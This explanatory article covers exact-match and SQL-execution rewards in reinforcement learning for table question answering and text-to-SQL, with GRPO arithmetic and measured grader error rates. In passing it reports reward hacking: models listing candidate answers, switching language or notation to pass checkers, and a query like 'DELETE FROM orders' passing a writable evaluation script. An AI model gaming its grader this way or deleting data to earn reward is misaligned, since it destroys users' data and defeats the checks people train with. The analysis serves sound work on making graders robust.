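# Exact-match and SQL-execution rewards in reinforcement learning, and how their precision compares with model-based grading

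## What a terminal reward is and how its errors are counted

Relational databases hold a large share of the world's business records in tables and answer requests written in a formal language called SQL. Most people who need the data cannot write SQL, so researchers have long tried to build programs that turn a question in ordinary language into either the answer or the SQL that would fetch it. Large language models now do this work. Many of the strongest systems on public leaderboards owe their results to reinforcement learning, a shift that *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) dates to 2025. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training question many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

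The score is usually a terminal reward, a single number given at the end of an attempt and based only on the final answer. In most of this work, the number comes from a rule-based check, a short fixed program that compares the model's output with a reference that annotators supplied. The main alternative is a model-based grader, a second language model that judges whether the output is correct. Both make mistakes, and because training amplifies whatever the grader accepts, the trained model can learn to repeat errors that the grader missed.

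### The two tasks

Suppose a shop keeps a table called `orders`.

| order_id | customer_id | year | amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2022 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 2023 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2023 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 | 2023 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 2023 | 90 |

In table question answering, the model reads the table and a question such as "How many orders came in during 2023?" and returns a value, here 4. In text-to-SQL, the model returns a query, which the database runs to compute the value. *Reasoning-Table* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) treats text-to-SQL as a branch of table question answering. That is reasonable, but a query should still be right after the table changes, while an answer only has to be right for the current table.

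The SQL needed to follow the later examples is small. `SELECT` names what to return and `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition, so this query returns 4:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE year = 2023`

`DISTINCT` drops repeats. Replacing `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)` gives 2, the number of different customers who ordered that year. `GROUP BY` sorts rows into groups and computes something for each one:

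`SELECT customer_id, SUM(amount) FROM orders GROUP BY customer_id`

This returns totals of 40, 45 and 90 for customers 7, 8 and 9. Finally, `JOIN` pairs rows from two tables. If a second table, `customers`, gives the names Ana, Ben and Chloe for customers 7, 8 and 9, then joining it to `orders` puts a name beside every order. Ben now appears once for each of his three orders, so a query that counts names without `DISTINCT` will count him three times. Models and human annotators both make this mistake.

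Two benchmarks supply most of the questions in this literature. *Spider* (2018), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, has 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases, and many of the queries need joins and grouping. BIRD, introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), has 12,751 questions over 95 larger and messier databases, with short notes explaining what the terms in a question mean in the data. Both benchmarks pair each question with a reference query, often called the gold query, which is the SQL that annotators supplied as the correct translation.

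### One training step

The usual training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO has the model try the same question several times and uses the results as a baseline, so it doesn't need a second network to predict how well the model should do.

Take the question "How many customers ordered in 2023?" and let the model make eight attempts, or rollouts. Two of them write a query with `DISTINCT`, which returns 2. The other six forget it and get 4. The check runs the reference query, sees 2, and gives the first two rollouts a reward of 1 and the rest 0. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage:

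advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token (word fragment) in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. It limits how far a single step can move the model and usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy.

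*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 rollouts per question and uses a close relative of GRPO. Each rollout can send up to five rounds of exploratory queries to the database before answering. A purely terminal reward does not score this exploration. A rollout that investigates the data carefully but makes an error in its last line scores 0, the same as gibberish, while one that misreads the question but happens to return the right rows scores 1.

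If all eight rollouts get the same reward, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The drift penalty still acts on such a group (*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, 2026), but nothing in the update favours right answers over wrong ones. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general version in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With rewards of 0 and 1, the update for a question points from the average rejected rollout towards the average accepted one, and its multiplier is exactly the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the rollouts are accepted and zero when all get the same reward.

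Unanimous groups are common. If the model succeeds on a question with probability p, a group of size G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight rollouts, this probability is under 1% when p is 50% and 66% when p is 5%. Bay and Yearick put the overall rate at 44% across the 215,608 problems of a real mathematics dataset. The usual remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to sample more questions than needed and throw the unanimous groups away. But more mixed groups do not guarantee a better model. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), filtering the questions raised the share of mixed groups in all twelve settings, but accuracy rose significantly in only four.

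The formula also weights rare outcomes heavily. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that an accepted rollout's advantage equals the square root of the ratio of rejected to accepted rollouts. A lone accepted rollout in a group of eight therefore gets √7, or about +2.65, compared with +1 in an evenly split group. A lone rejected rollout gets about −2.65. If the check is wrong about that one rollout, the error gets the largest weight the formula can give in a group of eight.

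### Why the field settled on rules

Rewarding a query by running it predates today's language models. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used this reward because ordinary training scores a query token by token against the reference, and so penalises harmless differences. For "which males are older than 18", a query can test age or gender first and return the same rows, but token-by-token scoring marks down whichever order the annotator did not choose. *Seq2SQL* instead executed the query and gave +1 for the correct result, −1 for a valid query with a wrong result and −2 for a query that was not valid SQL.

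Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for the `WHERE` part of the query, which raised accuracy on their test set modestly, from 57.1% to 59.4%. *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021) cites later work that also found limited benefit. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that a query can return the right result without expressing the question. For example, counting the names attached to a social security number gives the same result as counting the numbers themselves, unless people with different names share a number. They therefore also reported how often the text of the query matched the reference, knowing that this measure can reject correct queries that are written differently.

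Rule-based rewards became the default after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming, its code had to pass a set of tests. With only these checks and a reward for correct formatting, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The general approach is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

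DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict a score, on its reasoning tasks. Its main reason was reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns over a long run to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but that aren't good. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computation and complicates training. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for general helpfulness, which no rule could score, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that more steps might lead to hacking.

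That evidence concerns a model scoring general preferences. A grader that can see a reference answer has an easier job, so DeepSeek's experience doesn't settle how well one would do on SQL. *DeepSeek-R1* also says that reliable rules are hard to write for some tasks, such as writing. Questions about tables seemed a safe case for rules, because each comes with a reference answer or a query that a database can run. Lei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a short answer that matched the reference, or for a query whose result matched the reference query's result, and 0 otherwise, plus a small bonus for format. On one standard set of table questions, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 57.3% to 76.4%.

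### Counting the errors

A check produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. In the shop example, a false positive can occur when the question is how many customers ordered in 2022. The correct query counts distinct customers, but a model might write `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE year = 2022`, which counts orders. Ana placed the only order that year, so both queries return 1 and the check accepts the wrong one.

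Three rates summarise these errors. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the check accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Precision tends to matter most in training because it describes the rollouts that the update reinforces.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 rollouts and 300 are correct.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
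|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 285 | 70 | 355 |
| Rejected | 15 | 630 | 645 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Suppose a grader scores 1,000 rollouts, of which 300 are correct. If it accepts 285 of the correct rollouts and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Its precision is 285 out of 355, or about 80%, so about one reinforced rollout in five is wrong.

Now keep the check and swap in a better model, with 700 correct rollouts out of 1,000. At the same error rates the check accepts 665 of the correct ones and 30 of the 300 wrong ones, and precision jumps to 96%. With a weak model, or just a hard set of questions, on which only 50 rollouts in 1,000 are correct, precision falls to 33%. Writing c for the share of rollouts that are correct:

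precision = (recall × c) / (recall × c + false-positive rate × (1 − c))

Precision depends on both the check and the model. A figure measured on one model's outputs doesn't transfer to another model, or to the same model later in training. Precision is also lowest on hard questions, where GRPO gives the most weight to a lone success. If eight rollouts are all wrong and the check accepts each with probability 10%, at least one is rewarded 57% of the time. A group that should have given no training signal then pushes the model towards a wrong query. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Rollouts for one question tend to share a mistake, so false positives likely occur in fewer groups, with more of them in each affected group.

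Recall and the false-positive rate depend less than precision on which model is being graded, because recall is calculated only from correct outputs and the false-positive rate only from incorrect ones. But they aren't constant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such errors, concludes that a grader's mistakes shift as the model in training improves. A better model's wrong queries may well be nearly right, and so harder to catch.

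Zhu and colleagues report a "false positive rate" averaging 32.8%, but they divide by the number of rewarded queries, so in the terms used here the figure is one minus precision. In the worked example above, those two quantities are 20% and 10%. The figure Zhu and colleagues report did not fall during training, although it should have if the false-positive rate had stayed fixed while the model improved.

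### What "correct" refers to

All of these rates presuppose that somebody knows which outputs are really correct, and there are at least three things that could mean.

The narrowest criterion is agreement with the reference, which means the same answer, the same query text, or the same result on the training database. It is appealing because a rule can test it directly.

A stricter standard for queries is semantic equivalence. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, call two queries equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this for every pair of SQL queries, so every practical check is an approximation. Zhong et al. also work out which errors the common checks make. Strict exact match never accepts a non-equivalent query, because identical queries must be equivalent, but it rejects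 many equivalent ones. Since equivalent queries agree on every database, comparing results on a single database never rejects an equivalent query, but it accepts some non-equivalent ones. The order-counting query for 2022 is one of these, since the two counts differ as soon as a customer orders twice in that year.

However, a query equivalent to the reference query doesn't necessarily answer the user's question. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons a correct answer can fail to match the reference or a wrong one can match it. The output may differ only in form, such as the order of its columns. The question may have more than one fair reading. For example, the shop's "biggest customer" of 2023 is Ben by number of orders and Chloe by money spent. Or the reference query may be wrong. If the annotator forgot `DISTINCT` when counting the customers of 2023, the reference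 returns 4, a model that correctly returns 2 gets no reward, and a model that repeats the annotator's mistake gets full reward.

The error counts depend on the standard of correctness. If a query is correct only when it is equivalent to the reference query, comparing results on one database produces no false negatives. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) does list false negatives as a fault of this comparison, because it counts a query as correct when its output differs from the reference only in ways the user would not care about, such as a column's heading. If "correct" means returning the reference result on the training database, the comparison has a precision of 100% by definition, even if many of the accepted queries would mislead the person who asked.

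## Rewarding an exact match with a reference answer or reference query

*Table-R1* (2025) and *TableMind++* (2026) train language models to reason over tables, and both reward answers to table questions by exact match with the reference. The hard part is deciding what counts as a match, since a model can write the right value in many ways.

### Checking a table answer

Suppose the question is "What were total sales in 2023?" The four orders that year in the shop's table come to 135, so the reference is "135". A model reasons for several lines and ends with "$135.00." A typical check takes four steps:

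1. Extract the final answer. The prompt tells the model to put its answer between two tags, and the program keeps only the text between them.
2. Normalise both strings. Change capitals to lower case, trim spaces and the final full stop, drop currency signs and thousands separators, and rewrite numbers, dates and units in one standard form. "$135.00." becomes "135".
3. Split lists. If the reference holds several values, cut both strings at the separator and normalise each item.
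4. Compare the results and return 1 or 0.

Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which answer extraction alone changed scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. The grading program also needs a rule for outputs with two answers. If it accepts a match with either one, the model can learn to list candidate answers.

*MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a system that reads tables as images, normalises answers by ignoring case, punctuation, currency signs and thousands separators, turning percentages into fractions, and comparing lists as sets. Mistakes in such rules can change an answer's value. A program that splits at commas before it removes thousands separators turns 1,250 into a list of 1 and 250, and one that strips all punctuation turns −5 into 5 and 1.5 into 15.

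The reference answer has to be parsed as carefully as the model's output. The mathematics check in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two answers as strings, then tests for mathematical equivalence if they differ. Its developers found that they had to wrap the reference in the box notation that models use for final answers, because parsing the bare reference could change the expression.

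Some rules for comparing answers can't suit every question. Order shouldn't matter for "Which customers ordered in 2023?", but it does for "Rank the customers by spending". Comparing lists as sets ignores order but also drops repeats, so "Ben, Ben, Ben, Chloe" matches "Ben, Chloe", even though the repeats come from the careless join described earlier.

A numeric tolerance lets a checker accept rounded answers, but a relative tolerance allows larger errors as the reference number grows. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a mathematics checker with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 1,000, which may seem small for sums of money, would accept 2022 when the correct answer is the year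 2023.

Exact matching can reject a correct answer when a column already stores values as percentages. If the reference is "75" and the model answers "75%", a rule that converts percentages to decimals turns the answer into 0.75, which doesn't match. Accepting 75, 75% and 0.75 as equivalent fixes this, but it also accepts answers that are wrong by a factor of 100.

Finally, nobody ordered in 2021, so an annotator asked for that year's customers might write "none" or leave the answer blank. The program can sensibly treat the two as equal, but it then needs a separate check for missing answers. Without one, a rollout that never answered gets full reward when extraction fails and returns an empty string.

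The table below compares two rules on six pairs. The strict rule only trims leading and trailing spaces. The lenient rule uses the normalisation from *MERIT* and adds a tolerance of one part in 10,000.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | Strict | Lenient | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales in 2023? | 135 | $135.00. | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| Who ordered in 2023? | Ben, Chloe | Chloe, Ben | Reject | Accept | Yes |
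| Ben's share of the 2023 orders? | 75% | 0.75 | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| Rank customers by spending, highest first | Chloe, Ben, Ana | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Reject | Accept | No |
| Number of orders at a larger shop? | 12000 | 12001 | Reject | Accept | No |
| Date of the first order? | 2023-10-01 | October 1, 2023 | Reject | Reject | Yes |

The strict rule rejects all four correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The lenient rule accepts three of the four correct answers, but it also accepts two wrong ones. It still rejects the date. Lei and colleagues give that pair of dates, along with "7 days" and "one week", as examples of what string matching can't handle. A date parser would fix the date, but someone has to foresee each variation to write a fix for it.

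### Looser matching for longer answers

Exact match can fail completely as a reward on open-ended questions. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), where agents answer questions from a stored memory rather than from tables, the exact-match reward was zero throughout a run of several hundred steps. With only four rollouts per question, no group ever contained an exact match, so the formatting reward was the only training signal. Scoring each answer by how many words it shared with the reference raised the average task reward to 0.23 by the fifth step.

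Lei and colleagues match short answers exactly and grade SQL by comparing query results. For longer answers, they use two looser pass-or-fail tests. A long string passes if its F1 score reaches a threshold, and free text, such as a sentence describing a table, passes if its BLEU score reaches a threshold.

F1 measures shared words, ignoring case, punctuation and word order:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

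If the reference is "Ben placed the most orders in 2023", the wrong answer "Ana placed the most orders in 2023" shares six of seven words and gets a word-overlap F1 score of 0.86, while the correct answer "Nobody ordered more often than Ben" gets 0.15. The score ignores word order, so "Ana spent more than Ben" gets a 1 against the reference "Ben spent more than Ana", and no threshold can reject it.

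BLEU, a measure from machine translation, does take word order into account. In its usual form, it finds what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. "Ana spent more than Ben" scores 0 because neither of its four-word runs occurs in the reference. But one wrong word in a longer sentence lowers the score only slightly. If the reference is "In 2023 the shop took four orders worth a total of 135" and the model writes 90 instead of 135, the four shares are 11/12, 10/11, 9/10 and 8/9, and the score is 0.90.

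Lei and colleagues don't state either threshold, but the one for BLEU must be far below 0.90. For an earlier stage of training, they kept free-text examples that scored above 0.3. Even after training, their best model scored only 0.43 on free-text table questions and 0.28 on table descriptions. At a threshold that low, a fluent sentence with the wrong figure in it gets full reward. A threshold high enough to catch the error would reject nearly everything, including correct sentences worded differently from the reference.

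Exact-match rewards give good results for short answers. The model that rose to 76.4% in the run described earlier reached 80.1% when Lei and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of worked reasoning. They also trained a single model on seven sets of table questions, which raised its average from 46.7% to 62.6%, compared with 59.0% for GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

These test scores come from exact match or a similar accuracy measure, so a model can score higher by learning how a dataset's annotators write their answers, as well as by reading tables better. The effect of learning the annotators' style may be large. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables with nested headers, fine-tuning on answers without reasoning raised the score from 57.2% to 78.3%, nearly as high as the 80.6% from reinforcement learning. But on MultiHiertt, which needs calculations across several tables,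 the same fine-tuning lowered the score from 27.5% to 15.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 37.8%. The model trained on all seven sets also improved from 51.2% to 60.7% on TableBench, which it had not trained on. The annotators' style alone is unlikely to explain this improvement or the gain from reinforcement learning on MultiHiertt.

### How often answer checkers reject correct answers

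Two large audits have counted the errors answer checkers make. Both cover mathematics, where answers include fractions, roots and intervals that seldom appear in a table, so their error rates don't apply directly to answers taken from tables. Gupta and Joshi draw on both audits and conclude that rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers.

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or using a different typesetting command for the same fraction. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a false negative, with no need for anyone to judge it. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the kinds each checker is described as handling. The two lowest, at 53.8% and 79.9%, were different settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on half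 of the pairs of reference answer and rewrite. Papers rarely report their checker settings.

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the rejections in Math-Verify's default setting. For example, a full stop after "½" was enough to cause a rejection. A different checker never rejected a rewrite it could process, but it returned no result for 12.7% of the rewrites. If the training code assigns a reward of 0 when the checker crashes, a crash has the same effect on the model as a rejection.

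The rewrites aren't a sample of what models produce, so 53.8% is not an estimate of recall during training. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare forms such as sets. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer a large collection of mathematics problems. They gathered 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected even though each put its answer in the required box, then had two language models regrade them. The two models agreed that 87,000 of the responses (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake, which suggests that the figure isn't inflated. It could be too low, because it leaves out correct responses that either model missed.

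The abstract of *TinyV* presents the 38.5% figure as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the checker accepts 93% of correct answers (its recall). On average, it rejects 6.3 correct answers along with the 10 wrong ones, so 39% of its rejections are mistakes. A checker can therefore produce a figure like 38.5% while accepting the great majority of correct answers.

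The loss is more serious on hard questions. Xu and colleagues followed GRPO training on 5,000 of them and found that about 20% of rollouts were false negatives. In one comparison from early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of questions, while the language models found none for 35%. In the 15% of questions that account for the difference, the model being trained had produced a correct answer but learned nothing from it, because every rollout in the group received a reward of zero.

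A model can learn to avoid some of these rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe one model that switched to Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English, and another that added box notation to satisfy Math-Verify. But false negatives persisted in the runs that Xu and colleagues followed. The most common cause in their audit was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. Ordinary language is probably the main problem for tables too, since many table answers are words.

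Exact match is reliable for short answers that come from a closed set and have one customary written form, such as true-or-false labels, counts, years and names copied from a cell. It can also be reliable for dates, measurements, percentages and lists if somebody writes the normalisation for that dataset and reads a sample of the rejected answers. It is not reliable for answers written as sentences. Even with labels, a match only shows that the final answer is right, and a model that guesses between true and false will match half the time.

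### Matching the text of a query

The same SQL query can be written in different ways, so exact match suits SQL badly. Some systems reward it anyway, usually alongside a comparison of the query results. *ReEx-SQL* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds up five weighted rewards, one of which requires the model's query to be identical to the reference query. *MTSQL-R1* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose model answers a series of questions in conversation, gives a text match the same weight as a match of results. Its text match is strict about order and formatting.

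The simplest case where this goes wrong is a pair of queries from Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM dogs`

`SELECT COUNT(dog_id) FROM dogs`

The first query counts rows, and the second counts only rows in which `dog_id` has a value. The two are equivalent if the schema (the formal description of the database) forbids empty values in `dog_id`. Even then, a text match rejects whichever one the annotator did not write.

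In *ReEx-SQL*, the text match supplies at most 1 point of a possible 12, but GRPO can magnify its effect. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question return the right result and earn every other point, but only one matches the reference word for word. The rewards are one 12 and seven 11s. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale, so the matching rollout gets +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct rollout of the eight. The other seven get −0.38, though they are just as correct. On questions the model has already mastered, the text match can be the only thing left to learn from, and the model learns the annotator's style from it.

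*ReEx-SQL* reached 88.8% on Spider and 64.9% on BIRD with a 7-billion-parameter model, 2.7 and 2.6 points above ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Those gains come from the whole system, which also lets the model query the database while it reasons, so they are not evidence that rewarding a text match helps. Guo and colleagues have a clearer reason to reward exact match, since they also report it as a test score.

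Partial credit for similar text reduces the penalty for correct queries that are written differently from the reference, but it also rewards wrong queries that resemble it. Lei and colleagues tried a bonus equal to the number of adjacent token pairs that the two queries share, divided by the number that occur in either. If each bracket counts as a token, `COUNT(dog_id)` scores 0.50 against `COUNT(*)`, while `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cats` scores 0.71 although it counts the wrong animals. Adding the bonus raised accuracy on BIRD from 67.7% to 68.3%, a difference small enough that it might not appear again if the experiment were repeated.

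Clause matching is more principled. Spider's standard version, exact set matching, splits each query into parts such as `SELECT` and `WHERE` and compares the contents of each part as sets, so the order of conditions doesn't matter. Guo and colleagues use a graded variant to reward intermediate drafts of a query. Exact set matching still rejects `COUNT(dog_id)`, and the Spider program also accepts some wrong queries because, as Ascoli and colleagues found, it ignores `JOIN` conditions, the number of rows a query asks for, and `DISTINCT` outside functions such as `COUNT`.

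Their replacement, Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), parses each query into a tree, rewrites both trees into a standard form and compares them. Some of the rewriting only removes differences of style, such as capitalization, table aliases and column order. Another 26 rules cover deeper equivalences, and many of them apply only under an assumption that ETM can usually check in the schema. For example, ETM treats `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(dog_id)` as the same if the schema forbids NULLs in `dog_id`, and ignores `DISTINCT` on a column if the schema forbids repeats there.

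Ascoli and colleagues compared clause matching with ETM on queries from seven systems on Spider and five on BIRD. Clause matching wrongly rejected 3.2% to 17.5% of queries on Spider and 20.7% to 28.9% on BIRD, and it wrongly accepted 1.1% to 6.1% across both benchmarks. ETM wrongly rejected none on Spider and at most 2.7% on BIRD, and it wrongly accepted at most 0.3% on either.

These percentages are shares of all the queries a system wrote, right or wrong. The accuracy figures for BIRD add up only if read this way. Converting the percentages into recall and precision makes clause matching look much worse. C3, which prompts ChatGPT without example queries, got about 25% of BIRD questions right, but clause matching rejected most of those correct queries (20.7 of the 25 percentage points). The table gives the converted figures for C3 and for CodeS, a family of models fine-tuned on each benchmark's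 training queries.

| System and benchmark | Clause matching, recall | Clause matching, precision | ETM, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 on Spider | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| CodeS on Spider | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| C3 on BIRD | 18% | 81% | 89% |
| CodeS on BIRD | 21% | 87% | 98% |

ETM's precision is above 99% in all four rows. Clause matching has very low recall on BIRD largely because its parser fails on complex queries, and each failure counts as a mismatch. On Spider, clause matching accepts nearly all of the correct queries from CodeS, which learned to write SQL the way Spider's annotators do, but rejects 30% of those from C3, which did not. The rule about `COUNT` helped C3 the most, because ChatGPT tends to name a column where the annotators wrote an asterisk.

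ETM's own error rates are probably flattering. Ascoli and colleagues wrote the rules after going through the false negatives of clause matching on these benchmarks, then measured the result on the same benchmarks. Queries in another style would need rules that nobody has written yet, and each new rule can introduce false positives. One of the published rules, as printed, already does. It treats these two queries as equivalent on any database:

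`SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE amount = 20`

`SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE amount = 20)`

The first query selects orders worth 20. The second selects every order by any customer who has placed an order worth 20. On the shop's table, the first returns one order and the second three.

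## Rewarding a query by running it and comparing results

Running those last two queries tells them apart without any rules about SQL, because one returns a single row and the other returns three. Execution match passes a query that returns the same result as the reference query on a given database. It is the usual reward for training text-to-SQL models, but it requires a working database and a definition of what counts as the same result.

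### From the model's output to a verdict

A typical check takes five steps:

1. Extract the SQL from the code block where the prompt told the model to put it.
2. Open a copy of the database that queries can read but not change.
3. Run the model's query with a time limit. A query that raises an error or runs out of time gets 0.
4. Run the reference query on the same database, or load a result stored earlier.
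5. Compare the two results and return 1 or 0.

In *DualSQL*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) train a model that works over several turns, and they stop a rollout at its first formatting mistake. Without this rule, formatting mistakes carried no penalty as long as the final answer was right, so models made more of them until training collapsed.

The database has to be read-only because SQL can also change data. A copy of BIRD's evaluation script, in the code for *MAG-SQL* (Xie, Wu and Zhou, 2024), opens the database for writing and runs the model's query first, on the same connection as the reference query. If a question asks for a list of orders and the model submits `DELETE FROM orders`, its query returns no rows. The reference query then runs on an empty table and also returns no rows, so the results match and the model passes. This hardly matters when scoring a finished model, but a model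 in training could find the trick by chance and be rewarded for it. Chen and colleagues allow only read access. Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*, also block access to the network and other files.

The time limit stops queries that would otherwise run for hours. A join without a condition pairs every row of one table with every row of the other, so two tables of 100,000 rows produce 10 billion pairs. BIRD's script allows 30 seconds for both queries together, so a correct query can go unrewarded if the reference query is slow or the machine is overloaded. The script also returns 0 if the reference query fails, in which case no rollout can succeed and the model learns nothing from the question.

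Storing the reference results in advance reveals such failures before training starts. It also saves work, since all rollouts for a question share one reference. Martín-Abellán and Kröll store a hash of each result, a short code that changes if any value changes. A hash can only confirm that two results are identical, so a check that tolerates rounding or reordered columns needs the stored rows themselves.

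### Why verdicts can be unstable

Suppose the question is "Which customer placed the fewest orders?" and the reference query is:

`SELECT customer_id FROM orders GROUP BY customer_id ORDER BY COUNT(*) LIMIT 1`

`ORDER BY` sorts the customers by their number of orders, and `LIMIT 1` keeps the first. Customers 7 and 9 tie with one order each, and SQL doesn't define which of them comes first. If the reference query returns 7, the check rejects an equally good query that returns 9. `LIMIT` with no `ORDER BY` is even less predictable, since the database may return any qualifying rows.

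In *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) counted 335 questions in Spider's test set, about 15% of it, whose reference query ends with `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT`. Not all of these queries have ties in the data, but few of the questions the researchers read made clear that every tied row should be returned.

A better reference query can remove the problem. Zhu and colleagues rewrote such queries to return every row tied for the highest or lowest value, so the reference here would return both 7 and 9. The check would then reject a query that returns only one of them, which is fair if the question asks for "customers" but harder to justify if it asks for "the customer".

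Results also change with time. A reference query for "orders in the last 30 days" that reads the current date gives a different result each day, and any stored result goes out of date if the shop keeps taking orders. A snapshot, or frozen copy of the database, keeps the data constant, and questions that name a date don't depend on the day of the check. Not every company can supply a snapshot, and *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) gives the example of databases whose schemas keep changing.

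The snapshot should also fix the database software. SQLite evaluates 3/4 as 0, while MySQL gives 0.75. In *UNIQL*, Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026) translated the reference queries for 1,534 BIRD questions into the SQL dialects of 15 other systems and found that different systems can order tied rows differently. Two people reviewed each translation that failed the automatic comparison for a reason like this. Even with the data and software fixed, two correct queries can return different tied rows.

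### Rules for comparing two results

Suppose someone asks the shop for each year and the customers who ordered in it, without repeats. The table shows the reference query and two rollouts, one that omits `DISTINCT` and one that puts the customer before the year.

| Query | Rows returned |
|---|---|
| Reference: `SELECT DISTINCT year, customer_id FROM orders` | (2022, 7), (2023, 8), (2023, 9) |
| Missing `DISTINCT`: `SELECT year, customer_id FROM orders` | (2022, 7), (2023, 8), (2023, 8), (2023, 8), (2023, 9) |
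| Swapped columns: `SELECT DISTINCT customer_id, year FROM orders` | (7, 2022), (8, 2023), (9, 2023) |

BIRD's script turns each result into a set of rows and tests whether the two sets are equal. This removes the repeated rows for customer 8, so the query without `DISTINCT` passes even though it omits part of what was requested. The query with swapped columns fails, although its answer is usable, because the script compares each row as an ordered sequence of values, and (7, 2022) differs from (2022, 7).

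BIRD's script takes column order into account when it compares results, although Renggli and colleagues write that it doesn't. Chen and colleagues count the rejection of reordered columns among the script's faults, and attestql, a tool for auditing benchmark verdicts, reproduces BIRD's rule as the same comparison of sets.

Other rules give other verdicts on the same two queries:

| Comparison | Missing `DISTINCT` | Swapped columns |
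|---|---|---|
| Sets of rows (BIRD) | Accept | Reject |
| Multisets of rows | Reject | Reject |
| Multisets of rows, with columns in any order | Reject | Accept |
| One set of all the values, ignoring rows and columns | Accept | Accept |

A multiset is a set that keeps count of repeats. Gao and colleagues compare multisets by pairing each row of the model's result with an identical row of the reference result, removing both, and accepting the query only if no rows are left over. This catches the missing `DISTINCT` but can be unfair. In Spider's test set, 151 reference queries use `DISTINCT` on a plain list of columns, and Renggli and colleagues found that very few of those questions ask for unique results. On the rest, a multiset rule penalizes the model for not guessing that the annotator preferred unique rows.

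The set rule only misses repeated rows in the final output. If a query leaves `DISTINCT` out of a `COUNT`, the number changes, as when the shop's count of customers for 2023 came to 4 instead of 2. Any of these comparisons will catch that error.

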